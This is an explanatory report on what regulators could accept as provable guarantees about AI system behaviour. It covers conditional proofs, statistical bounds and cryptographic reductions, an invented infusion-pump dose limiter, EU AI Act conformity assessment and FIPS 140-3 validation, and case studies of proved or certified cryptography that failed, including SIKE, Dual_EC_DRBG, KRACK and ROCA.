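# What regulators could accept as a provable guarantee about AI system behaviour

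## What a provable guarantee says and where a regulator could use it

A provable guarantee is a mathematical statement about how a system behaves, with a proof that it is true. Engineers have long used such proofs where faults can kill people or cost a great deal of money; *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) mentions controllers in aircraft and medical devices. Proofs appeal to AI regulators because they can cover every input, whereas tests cover only the inputs somebody tried.

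Such a guarantee is always conditional, though. Its form is

$$\text{If assumptions } A_1, \dots, A_n \text{ hold, then system } S \text{ has property } P,$$

sometimes with a probability attached to $P$. The proof establishes the step from the assumptions to the property. Whether the assumptions are true of a particular machine in a particular hospital is a separate question, and somebody has to go and look.

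A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program on the machine can access. The seL4 developers proved that the kernel's binary code, on two families of processor, does what its specification describes and nothing more. They also proved that nobody can change or read data through the kernel without permission. The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says faults can still occur in the assumptions, but argues that an exhaustive list of them still helps, because someone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few small, specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code.

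*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, judged that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI models behave. It considered proofs more immediately useful for the things around a model, such as AI-written code and containment measures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that AI coding agents may make such proofs practical to apply widely, for instance to access controls and to limits on copying data out of a system.

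### Proofs, statistical bounds and reductions

People use the word "guarantee" for three different things. One is a deterministic proof, which shows that a property holds for every input in a stated set, with no probability involved. A single counterexample in that set would refute it. The seL4 proofs are of this kind.

A statistical bound comes from testing a sample. If $p$ is the true failure rate in use and $U$ is an upper limit that the testers calculate from their results, the guarantee is

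$$\Pr[\,p \le U\,] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

$U$ describes the system, while $\delta$ is the chance that the testers drew a misleading sample. A certificate that puts the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence is compatible with nearly a thousand failures a day in a system that people use a million times a day, and the procedure behind it may give a false limit one time in twenty. Certifying a lower failure rate takes more tests. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certification framework for AI regulation that defines acceptable risk quantitatively and provides a way to verify that a system meets that definition.

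*Controllable AI* (2026) recommends certificates with a stated confidence level that regulators could adopt now. It argues that developers can overfit or game a benchmark score, while a certificate does not depend on any particular distribution of prompts and comes with the conditions under which it can fail. This is an advantage, but a bound based on samples still depends on the sampling rule, so a regulator would want to see that rule as well as the result.

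Cryptographers mostly use a third method, the reduction. They have no outright proof that attacks on most everyday encryption are impossible. Instead, they prove that anyone who broke the system could turn the attack into a solution to a famous hard problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. If the problem is hard, the system is secure. The strength of this guarantee depends partly on how much computing time the conversion adds. If a one-day attack converts into a factoring method that takes a million years, the attack could exist without contradicting anything mathematicians believe about factoring. The hardness of the problem is also a conjecture, supported by decades of failed attempts to solve it, and a new algorithm could suddenly disprove it without any change to the product.

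### What a guarantee assumes

The assumptions fall into five kinds. One is the *adversary model*, which specifies how much computing power and access an attacker has and which changes to an input the attacker can make. A proof that an image classifier keeps its answer when an attacker slightly alters every pixel does not cover an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign.

The *distribution assumption* is that cases in use arise in the same way as the test cases. Statistical bounds nearly always need it. A failure rate measured on adults in one hospital may be badly wrong for a children's ward.

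The *specification* is the precise statement of the property. The seL4 developers write that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The proposal in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) has the same limitation. The paper proposes that an AI agent attach to an important action a short cryptographic proof that the action obeyed a formally written rule. Anyone could then check that the agent obeyed the rule, subject to the proof system's assumptions. The paper acknowledges that the proof does not show whether the rule captures safety or legality.

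Aguarantee also depends on the *match between the proved model and the running system*. Proofs apply to an idealised description, in which numbers may have unlimited precision and messages always arrive. *Towards Responsible AI* warns that its own guarantees hold in the ideal model, and matter in reality only so far as the model describes reality well. A mismatch can also be as simple as a hospital running version 4 of a system when the proof covers version 3.

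Last, the *trusted base* is everything the proof relies on without proving it, such as hardware, compilers, unverified code and the program that checked the proof. These kinds sometimes overlap, so a processor that miscalculates could go under match or trusted base. The label matters less to a regulator than having somebody responsible for each item.

### An invented example: a pump with a dose limiter

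An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein. In a hypothetical pump, a neural network reads the patient's pulse and breathing every minute and requests a dose of $u_t$ milligrams. Proving anything useful about the network is very hard, so the maker puts a limiter, a few dozen lines of ordinary code, between the network and the motor.

The limiter holds the patient's weight $w$ and a cap $c$, the most drug per kilogram that doctors allow in an hour. The hourly allowance is $M = c \cdot w$. For a patient of 70 kg and a cap of 0.1 mg per kg, that is 7 mg. Each minute the limiter grants the dose

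$$d_t = \min\Big(\max(u_t, 0),\; M - \sum_{s=t-59}^{t-1} d_s\Big),$$

which is the request or whatever is left of the allowance, whichever is smaller. If the network produces something that is not a number, the limiter grants zero.

The claim is that the doses in any 60 consecutive one-minute steps add up to at most $M$. Before the pump starts, all doses are zero, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds for the latest 60 steps. Doses are never negative, so without the oldest step the other 59 still add up to at most $M$, and the remaining allowance is zero or more. The new dose cannot exceed that allowance, so the new total of 60 is also at most $M$. The proof doesn't depend on how $u_t$ was produced, so the cap holds even if the network is badly trained or a hacker controls it completely.

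The guarantee depends on many assumptions, but none about the data distribution, which is unusual for a claim about a system that contains a neural network.

| Assumption | Kind | What happens if it is false | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every command to the motor passes through the limiter | Match | A manual "extra dose" button with its own wire to the motor adds drug that the limiter never counts | A test laboratory, from the circuit and the code |
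| The weight is correct | Match | A nurse types 154 (pounds) for a 70 kg patient, and the allowance rises from 7 to 15.4 mg | Ward staff, for each patient |
| The clock is right | Trusted base | The clock jumps forward an hour for summer time, the record empties, and a second full 7 mg can follow at once | A test laboratory, then the maker in service |
| The record of doses survives a restart | Match | Switching the pump off and on restores the full allowance | A test laboratory, by pulling the plug |
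| The motor gives the dose it receives, and the bag has the strength on its label | Trusted base | A double-strength bag doubles every dose | The maker for the motor, the pharmacy for the bag |
| The compiler and processor run the limiter as written | Trusted base | The proved code and the running code differ | The maker or a specialist evaluator |
| Attackers cannot alter the weight, the cap or the limiter | Adversary model | An attacker raises the cap | A security tester |
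| The cap is safe for this drug and patient | Specification | The pump keeps to a harmful limit | Doctors and medical reviewers |

A laboratory can check some of these assumptions once, before the pump is sold. It cannot check the patient's weight in advance, because that differs for each patient. The regulator can only make entering the correct weight a condition of use, and perhaps require the pump to prompt for it twice.

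The specification has another flaw that rechecking the proof would not reveal. The limiter counts in one-minute steps. Suppose it grants 7 mg at the very end of one step, nothing for the next 59 steps, and 7 mg at the very start of the following step. The theorem still holds, but the patient has received 14 mg in about 59 minutes. A doctor who understood the guarantee as "never more than 7 mg in an hour" would be wrong by a factor of two. The fix is easy (subtracting the last 60 doses instead of 59), but finding the flaw requires comparing the formula with what doctors want. The cap also doesn't prevent underdosing, since a network that always requests zero satisfies the theorem but leaves the patient in pain.

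### Standards

A guarantee can enter regulation in three places. The earliest is a standard, a document in which a recognised body sets requirements or test methods for many manufacturers to follow. A standard for pumps could prescribe a limiter of a certain form, require a proof that a computer can check, and set out tests for the clock and for restarts.

In the European Union, authorities must treat a product as meeting the law if it follows a harmonised standard. To create one, the European Commission asks the European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to turn a law's requirements into technical specifications, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof to public authorities, who would have to disprove conformity. Article 40 of the AI Act, the EU's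 main law on artificial intelligence, limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers.

A mistake in the specification becomes more serious once it is in a harmonised standard. If a committee had copied the 60-step rule into such a standard, a pump that can give 14 mg in 59 minutes might be presumed to conform, and an authority that objected would have to make the case that it does not.

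For AI the question is still mostly open. The Commission has requested standards on ten subjects, including accuracy and robustness, both of which the AI Act requires of high-risk systems. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard has been published and the rest are in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies the published standard as EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

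Besides the delays in standards committees, Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that AI systems are hard to standardise because they are random and depend on data. Kuch and Kirmes, writing from the German accreditation body in *AI Certification*, say that something more basic is missing, an agreed measure of robustness and a threshold above which a model counts as robust. A theorem could supply the measure, but setting the threshold would still be a decision about acceptable risk.

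### Audits and certification

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets its requirements. Kuch and Kirmes set out the international vocabulary for it. The maker (first party), a customer (second party) or an independent body (third party) can assess a product. Only an accredited third party may certify. Accreditation means that another body has examined the certifier's competence and impartiality. In this vocabulary, an audit examines an organisation and its management, while inspection and testing cover data, models, software and hardware. Writers on AI policy often use "audit" more loosely, for any outside examination of a system.

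Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers assess themselves for most of the listed uses. Biometric systems need a notified body, an officially designated outside assessor, if no harmonised standard or substitute specification is available. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, keeps high-risk AI in medical devices under the assessment procedure of their own product law and makes the AI Act's requirements part of that procedure. A proof about a dose cap would cover only a small part of that assessment. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists seven groups of requirements, from risk management and data to human oversight.

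A guarantee that covers only this small part of the system could still be valuable. Kuch and Kirmes hold that certifiers can assess deep neural networks only indirectly, mainly through the management of the company that makes or runs them. But an inspector can assess the pump's limiter directly by reading its code, running the proof through a checker and tracing the wire to the motor. *Position* (2026) argues that governments already demand safety claims that present methods cannot verify, and that substitutes for verification are taken as more conclusive than they are. A certificate for the limiter would add to that problem if it were titled "safe AI pump" instead of the accurate "dose cap, under these eight assumptions".

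### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Infusion pumps already have safety cases, which the US Food and Drug Administration recommended for new and modified pumps in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014). *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015) quotes the agency's definition, which asks for an argument that the pump "adequately addresses hazards associated with its intended use within its environment of use". According to RAPS, a regulatory affairs organisation, the guidance calls for each case to have a claim about the device, an argument for the claim and evidence for the argument.

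For the invented pump, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for adults on a general ward. A claim below it would be that the network cannot cause an overdose. The theorem is the argument for that claim, and each row of the table becomes a smaller claim that needs its own evidence: an inspection report for the wiring, test results for the clock, a trial with nurses for the weight. Separate branches would cover air in the tube, a flat battery and too little drug.

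A written argument suits a conditional guarantee better than a pass-or-fail certificate does, because it keeps the assumptions visible and a reviewer can challenge them one at a time. The drawback is that the maker writes the argument for its own product, and the reviewer must be skilled enough to notice a missing part of the argument. A standard would save them both some of this work.

### What a regulator has to be able to do

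Before relying on a guarantee in any of these places, a regulator must be able to check it. A small program can easily verify every step of a machine-readable proof. But human experts must compare the formal claim with the harm that people care about, and checking the assumptions requires access to the product.

The regulator must also be able to tie the guarantee to a specific version of the software, for example by recording a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the pump's maker retrains the network, the dose cap still holds because its proof does not depend on the network, but the evidence that the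 pump relieves pain may no longer apply. Changing a line in the limiter puts the cap in doubt until somebody runs the proof again.

Limiting the scope means writing down the operational domain, the conditions of use under which the guarantee is meant to hold. For the pump, these could be one drug, adult patients, and wards that weigh people in kilograms. The Act's notion of intended purpose similarly includes the specific context and conditions of use.

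Finally, the regulator or certifier must be able to withdraw the guarantee. Under Article 44 of the Act, certificates from notified bodies last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for the listed uses, and can be renewed after reassessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault in time. The notified body can do this only if it learns of the fault. Nurses who type pounds into the kilogram field will do so on wards, perhaps years after the laboratory has finished, and the proof will still check. To find such faults, the Act requires providers to collect and review experience from use under a monitoring plan. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for that plan.

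## Government validation of cryptographic modules

Governments have certified encryption products since the 1990s, and the security of those products rests partly on proofs. The certificate covers a cryptographic module, a component such as a chip, plug-in card or software library that holds secret keys and uses them to encrypt or sign data. US federal agencies and the contractors that operate modules for them must use modules that meet a standard called FIPS 140-3. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019) announced it as the successor to a 2001 standard. In November 2026, NIST's *IUT list* of modules under test included a cockpit voice and flight data recorder.

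The chain from theorem to certificate has six steps, and the testing laboratory takes most of them on trust.

| Step | What it contributes | Who stands behind it | Does the laboratory check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness assumption | Nobody can solve a certain problem, such as factoring, in a feasible time | Researchers who keep trying | No |
| Reduction proof | Breaking the scheme would mean solving the problem | The proof's authors and readers | No |
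| Algorithm standard | The exact steps and constants | NIST | No |
| Key length | A size that defeats the best known attacks | NIST | Only that the module uses a permitted size |
| Implementation | Code or circuits that follow the standard | The maker | Yes |
| Certificate | A record that a named version passed | The US and Canadian governments | It supplies the evidence |

### What a reduction proves, in numbers

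*Another Look at Provable Security* (Menezes, 2012) divides a security proof into three parts: a definition of what the attacker can do and wants to achieve, an assumption about the underlying problem, and a reduction that connects them.

In one well-known scheme, the signer applies a hash function to the message to get a fixed-size number, then applies a secret RSA key to that number. The hard problem is doing the second step without the key.

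Suppose somebody has a method for forging signatures. A mathematician can turn it into a method for solving the hard problem by running the forger in a simulation and planting the problem as the hash of one message. If the forger forges a signature on that message, the signature is the solution. But a forger who computes $2^{40}$ hashes (about a trillion) has $2^{40}$ messages to pick from, so the mathematician must expect to run the simulation about $2^{40}$ times.

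If a forgery takes $T$ steps, solving the problem this way takes about $2^{40}\,T$. Assume that the problem cannot be solved in fewer than $2^{128}$ steps. Then

$$2^{40}\,T \ge 2^{128}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T \ge 2^{88}.$$

Cryptographers call a reduction *tight* if this loss is close to 1. An attacker who can run $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about ten trillion years for $2^{128}$ steps, but only about ten years for $2^{88}$. The theorem therefore cannot rule out a ten-year attack, though none may exist.

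The proof also idealises the hash function. The mathematician can plant the problem only by controlling what the function returns, so the proof treats it as a *random oracle*, a black box that returns a random number for each new input. A real hash function is a published program that anyone can run, so strictly speaking the theorem applies to a scheme that no product contains.

### The dispute over "provable security"

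Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to security and frequently produces confusing and misleading papers. Part of their complaint is that a close reader can find a loss of $2^{40}$ or a random oracle in the theorem, but people leave out both when they describe the scheme as "provably secure".

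The complaint extends to widely used designs. In *Another Look at Tightness II*, Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2016) discuss loose proofs for HMAC, a common way of authenticating messages, and for lattice-based cryptography, the basis of several newer standards. They say that leading researchers often fail to take the gaps seriously. Koblitz and Menezes's *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* also criticises incomplete protocol descriptions and security definitions that leave out side channels, such as the time or power a device uses while it handles a key.

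Oded Goldreich, a theoretical computer scientist, replied to an early version of the 2007 paper with an essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), which accused the pair of misconceptions about theoretical research in cryptography. Other defenders of proofs point out that since the 1990s many papers have given the loss as an explicit formula, so anyone who chooses a key length can allow for it. They add that even a loose proof rules out a large class of design errors, because it shows that no attack within the model can avoid the hard problem entirely. They also note that the known schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function are artificial, and that researchers built them to show that such schemes can exist.

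These replies are good enough for a cryptographer, but a purchasing officer who sees "provably secure" will not look up the formula. A regulator could address much of this problem by requiring the loss and the idealisations to appear beside the claim, though somebody would still have to decide how much loss is acceptable.

### Key lengths and security levels

An algorithm standard specifies every step of the algorithm, its constants and the permitted key lengths. Cryptographers compare key lengths across algorithms by converting them into security levels. A level of $s$ bits means that the best known attack takes about $2^s$ steps.

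For RSA, the best known attack on ordinary computers is a factoring method called the number field sieve, and it is far faster than trying every possible factor. NIST's guidance to laboratories has estimated the level of a $k$-bit RSA key as

$$s \approx \frac{1.923\,\sqrt[3]{k\ln 2}\;\sqrt[3]{(\ln(k\ln 2))^2}-4.69}{\ln 2}.$$

This gives 80 bits of security for a 1024-bit key, 110 for a 2048-bit key and 132 for a 3072-bit key. NIST's tables list 112 for the 2048-bit key and 128 for the 3072-bit key.

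The formula describes the best *known* attack and does not account for the reduction. For the proof itself to guarantee 128 bits of security despite a loss of $2^{40}$, a standards committee would have to aim for 168 bits. By the same formula, that would require keys of about 5,300 bits instead of 2,900, and signatures would be noticeably slower. Committees have generally not asked for this, so the security level on a data sheet is an estimate based on the history of attacks. The proof provides separate, mostly qualitative support.

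### What the laboratory tests

Testing happens in two stages. In the first, under the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP), a laboratory feeds chosen inputs to an implementation of the algorithm and compares the outputs with the correct ones. This finds most programming mistakes, but an implementation that goes wrong on one input in a billion billion would almost certainly pass.

A validated module needs an algorithm certificate, but the certificate alone is not enough, as NIST explained in 2008. The whole module goes through the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), run jointly by the US and Canadian governments. The program uses the international standards ISO/IEC 19790 for its requirements and ISO/IEC 24759 for its test methods. According to NIST, the laboratory sends its results to the CMVP, which reviews them, settles any questions with the laboratory and adds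 the module to a public database.

The requirements cover much more than arithmetic. The NIST summary of FIPS 140-3 lists, among other things, the module's interfaces, operator authentication, software, physical security, key management and self-tests. The standard has four levels of increasing strictness, which it describes as qualitative. These levels are separate from security levels in bits, so a level 1 software library and a level 4 tamper-resistant box can run the same algorithm with the same key length.

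NIST Special Publication 800-140 requires some evidence from the vendor and some from the tester, and it lets the CMVP add, change or delete items of either kind. Government reviewers work mostly from the laboratory's report. The CMVP has no detailed information about a module while it is still at the laboratory.

The laboratory checks a product against a written standard. It does not try to factor a 2048-bit number, recheck the security reduction or ask where the standard's constants came from. Laboratories can also miss faults in what they do check, and some certified chips have proved weak. The division of labour is still sensible, because hundreds of makers can rely on one judgement about how hard factoring is, which specialists examine continually, and each laboratory needs only the skills to compare a product with a document.

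### The certificate and the purchasing rules

A certificate applies to a named version of a module. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from a security vendor, tells buyers to match the certificate to the exact software or firmware version they run, because a certificate for one version does not cover others in the same product family. Under purchasing rules, cloud services for federal agencies must use validated modules for protected data, and so must Department of Defense contractors. NIST treats data encrypted by a non-validated module as unprotected.

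Exact matching prevents a maker from certifying one product and selling another, but it also means that a module repaired to fix a security flaw counts as a new version. Until the CMVP accepts the change, an agency can run either the validated module with the flaw or the repaired module without a certificate. The CMVP has shorter procedures for certain changes, which reduce the delay but do not remove it. AI developers who update their models every few weeks would face this problem far more often than makers of encryption hardware do.

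Certificates also expire on fixed dates. The CMVP stopped taking most submissions under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, in April 2022, and NIST scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a "Historical" list after 21 September 2026. Allison notes in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that agencies "should not include" such modules in new procurements. According to the vendor guide *FIPS 140-2 Expiration*, existing installations do not automatically become unusable. Because the deadline reflects a change in the test standard, a module may lose its active status even if nobody has found a fault in it.

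### Slow erosion: RSA

The hardness assumption weakens in a different way, as better computers and software make factoring easier. The public can follow this progress through the RSA challenge numbers, each the product of two large primes that were kept secret or discarded.

Two factoring records were broken within 16 days in September 2026. Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number whose security level Cook puts at 74 bits in *New RSA number factored*. On 19 September Stephen Weis factored RSA-896 with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published the two factors in *RSA-896* (2026). Anyone can check the result by multiplying them. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing.

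This was a faster implementation of a known method, so the security-level formula still works. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* extrapolates that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. Factoring a 2048-bit key would take roughly a trillion GPU-years on the same hardware and software.

*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found more efficient ways to factor 1024-bit RSA keys and to forge their signatures. NIST had stopped allowing keys of this length for new signatures after 2013, well over a decade before the threat became pressing, so its retirement schedule worked well.

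NIST planned to discourage the use of 2048-bit keys from 2030 and forbid it from 2035, mainly because a large quantum computer could factor them quickly. On 3 December 2026, NIST said it would soon publish a more aggressive timetable (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

### Sudden collapse: SIKE and the disclosures of December 2026

A schedule is of little use if an assumption fails all at once. SIKE was a candidate in NIST's selection of post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Its security rested on the assumed difficulty of a problem about maps between elliptic curves. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) traces the underlying scheme to 2011 and puts the generic attack on an ordinary computer at about $p^{1/4}$ steps, where $p$ is the prime number that sets the key size. In the smallest version, $p$ has 434 bits,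 so the generic attack takes about $2^{108}$ steps.

NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack with working code. It broke the smallest version of SIKE in less than an hour and the largest, which aimed at NIST's highest security level, in about 20 hours (Sutherland, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, 2022). David Jao, one of the inventors of the underlying scheme, accepted the result on NIST's public forum and congratulated the attackers (*Key recovery attack on SIDH*, 2022).

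The attack showed that the problem underlying SIKE was easy, which eleven years of study had not revealed. The reduction, which proves that SIKE is secure if that problem is hard, is still correct. NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard, so no laboratory had certified a module on the basis of it. This was thanks to the long, public selection process, and to some luck in the timing.

On 2 December 2026, three US government offices disclosed in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, and that NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected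 algorithms. Soghoian collects the outside guesses, several of which point to P-256, an elliptic curve that NIST approved and much of the internet uses.

In early December 2026, an agency could look up a module and find an active certificate, but it had no way to learn whether the mathematics behind the module was sound. Any weakness in the mathematics would already have been there when the module passed its tests. Secrecy gives defenders time to switch, but it also keeps certificate holders from knowing which certificates to distrust.

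A standard can also survive a theoretical advance. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on the structured lattices behind two NIST post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a review group of cryptographers, found that the attack becomes relatively better as certain dimensions of the problem grow. It is infeasible at the sizes in the standards, where breaking even the smallest keys would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. The group advised organisations to continue the switch to post-quantum cryptography, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics and design systems in which one scheme can quickly replace another. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised at the government's urgency because the new algorithms are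 all relatively young. SIKE is a reason to take that worry seriously, and combining an old scheme with a new one is a reasonable response.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: who chose the constants?

All of this depends on an honest and competent standards body. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator written by the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes breaking foreign codes. Encryption keys come from such generators, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys.

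The standard fixed two points on an elliptic curve, $P$ and $Q$. The generator holds a secret number $s$. At each step it computes $sP$, which becomes the next secret number, and $sQ$, most of which it releases as output. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number $d$ such that $P = dQ$. Then

$$d\,(sQ) = s\,(dQ) = sP .$$

An eavesdropper who knows $d$ takes one block of output, tries the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 bits that the generator holds back, and multiplies each candidate by $d$. One of the results is the next secret number, which lets the eavesdropper predict all of the generator's later output. Without $d$, the calculation is believed to be infeasible, so only someone who knows $d$ could use the back door.

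Two Microsoft cryptographers pointed out this possibility in 2007. The algorithm stayed in the standard, and dozens of commercial software libraries on NIST's validation list included it. Laboratories had no reason to object, since their task was to confirm that a module implemented the generator correctly, and a correct implementation included the weakness.

In September 2013, news reports based on documents from Edward Snowden described the NSA's efforts to weaken cryptographic standards. About 70 government vendors were still using Dual_EC_DRBG at the time, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). NIST immediately advised against using it and removed it from its standards the following April, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, find that the affair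 made some governments and companies more eager to write their own cryptographic standards instead of relying on American ones.

NIST's advisers blamed the weak standard on too little expertise inside the institute and too much trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. Richard George, a retired NSA cryptographer, maintains that the points were random and that nobody knows the relationship between them. Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists* reports his denial and, more usefully, observes that the reviewers asked whether the algorithm *did* have a back door when they should have asked whether it *could* have one. A reviewer can answer the second question from the published formulas alone. A standard remedy is to derive constants from a public starting value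 by a published procedure, so that anyone can repeat the calculation instead of relying on George's word.

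## Proved and certified systems that failed outside their assumptions

SIKE failed because of its mathematics, and Dual_EC_DRBG because of its constants. A valid theorem can also give little protection if one of its assumptions is false. This happened with the Wi-Fi handshake and millions of certified chips in 2017, and again with chips from the same manufacturer in 2024. Researchers have also found bugs in software with machine-checked proofs, without refuting any of the theorems.

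### KRACK: a gap between two proofs

A phone that joins a protected Wi-Fi network first exchanges four messages with the access point, the radio in the router. In this four-way handshake, each side confirms that the other knows the network's secret, and they agree on a fresh key for encrypting data. In 2005 He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the key stays secret even from an attacker who alters and replays the messages. After the KRACK attack on the handshake, the cryptographer Matthew Green still thought their proof seemed correct (*Falling through the KRACKs*, 2017).

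Other cryptographers had proved that the encryption itself is secure, on one condition. The sender encrypts each packet with the key and a packet number, called a nonce, and no nonce may repeat under the same key. The key and the nonce together produce a string of bits $z$, which the sender combines with the message by exclusive-or (written $\oplus$). If two messages $m_1$ and $m_2$ share a nonce, they share $z$, and an eavesdropper who records the encrypted packets $c_1$ and $c_2$ can compute

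$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = (m_1 \oplus z) \oplus (m_2 \oplus z) = m_1 \oplus m_2 .$$

The key has dropped out. Anyone who can guess $m_1$, and much network traffic is predictable, can now read $m_2$.

Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven, discovered how to make the nonces repeat. The phone installs the key when the third handshake message arrives. Radio messages often get lost, so an access point that receives no reply sends the third message again. The phone then installs the same key again and resets its packet counter. An attacker within range only has to block the phone's reply and wait, and background noise can have the same effect without an attacker.

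The attack, which Vanhoef named KRACK, reveals neither the key nor the Wi-Fi password, so everything the 2005 paper proved is still true. The model in that paper had no step for installing the key, so the proof did not limit how often a phone could install it. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) points out that the handshake had gone more than a decade without an attack other than password guessing. The handshake and the encryption each had a security proof, but no proof covered the two together.

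The missing assumption, the condition on nonces, was already in the encryption theorems, and engineers who programmed the handshake knew that the third message could arrive twice. But it was nobody's job to connect the two facts. Vanhoef connected them more or less by accident while double-checking a claim about the OpenBSD operating system for another paper, when he noticed the line of code that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

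The weakness was in the Wi-Fi standard, so a product that followed it correctly was probably vulnerable. The result was worse on Linux and Android 6, which followed the standard's suggestion to erase the key from memory after installing it. When the third message came again, these systems installed the erased key, which was all zeros.

There was no certificate to withdraw. Around 14 July 2017, Vanhoef wrote to the makers of the products he had tested. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such warnings, alerted other companies on 28 August, and the public learned of the flaw in October. The Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies that devices work together, said it would add a test for the flaw to its certification programme. This helped buyers of new devices, but people with old phones needed an update from the manufacturer.

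### ROCA: certified chips with predictable primes

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. The maker writes a *security target*, which states what the product protects, against which attackers, and under which assumptions about its surroundings. An accredited laboratory evaluates the product against this document, and a national authority, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), issues the certificate. Evaluation levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, and a higher level means a more thorough examination.

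Infineon, a German manufacturer, supplies chips for identity cards, passports, laptops and security tokens, along with a software library that generates RSA keys. Devices with this library held Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+ and certificates under FIPS 140-2. The belief that an RSA key $N$ is hard to factor assumes that somebody chose its two primes at random. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that every prime from Infineon's library had the form

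$$p = k M + (65537^{a} \bmod M),$$

where $M$ is the product of the first several dozen primes, the same for all keys of a similar length. Only $k$ and $a$ vary. In a 512-bit key each prime has 256 bits, but $M$ accounts for 219 of them. This leaves 37 bits for $k$ and 62 for $a$, so the library chose from about $2^{99}$ candidates instead of about $2^{256}$.

Even $2^{99}$ is far too many to try. The attack uses Don Coppersmith's method, which quickly finds the rest of a prime once about half of its information is known. A correct guess of $a$ provides that information, but a 2048-bit key has about $2^{255}$ possible guesses. Because $M$ provides much more information than the method needs, the researchers left out some of its prime factors. The primes still have the same form with the smaller $M$, but far fewer values of $a$ give different results. This reduced the search to about $2^{34}$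 guesses, or 21 billion, at a fifth of a second each.

| Key length (bits) | Longest time on one processor core | Rented Amazon computers | Electricity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.93 hours | $0.06 | $0.002 |
| 1024 | 97 days | $76 | $1.78 |
| 2048 | 141 years | $40,305 | $944 |
| 3072 | $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ years | $8 \times 10^{27}$ dollars | $1.9 \times 10^{26}$ dollars |
| 4096 | 1.28 billion years | $366 billion | $8.6 billion |

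These are worst cases, and the average is half as much. Many computers can share the work, so a thousand cores would factor any 2048-bit key within about 51 days. The researchers factored real 512-bit and 1024-bit keys and extrapolated the rest from timings. A longer key is not always harder to factor, because the library changes $M$ in steps. A 4096-bit key is easier to factor than a 3072-bit one, and a 1280-bit key is harder than a 2048-bit one. On the processor used in the experiment, 141 years is roughly $2^{64}$ clock cycles, far short of the 112-bit level in NIST's tables.

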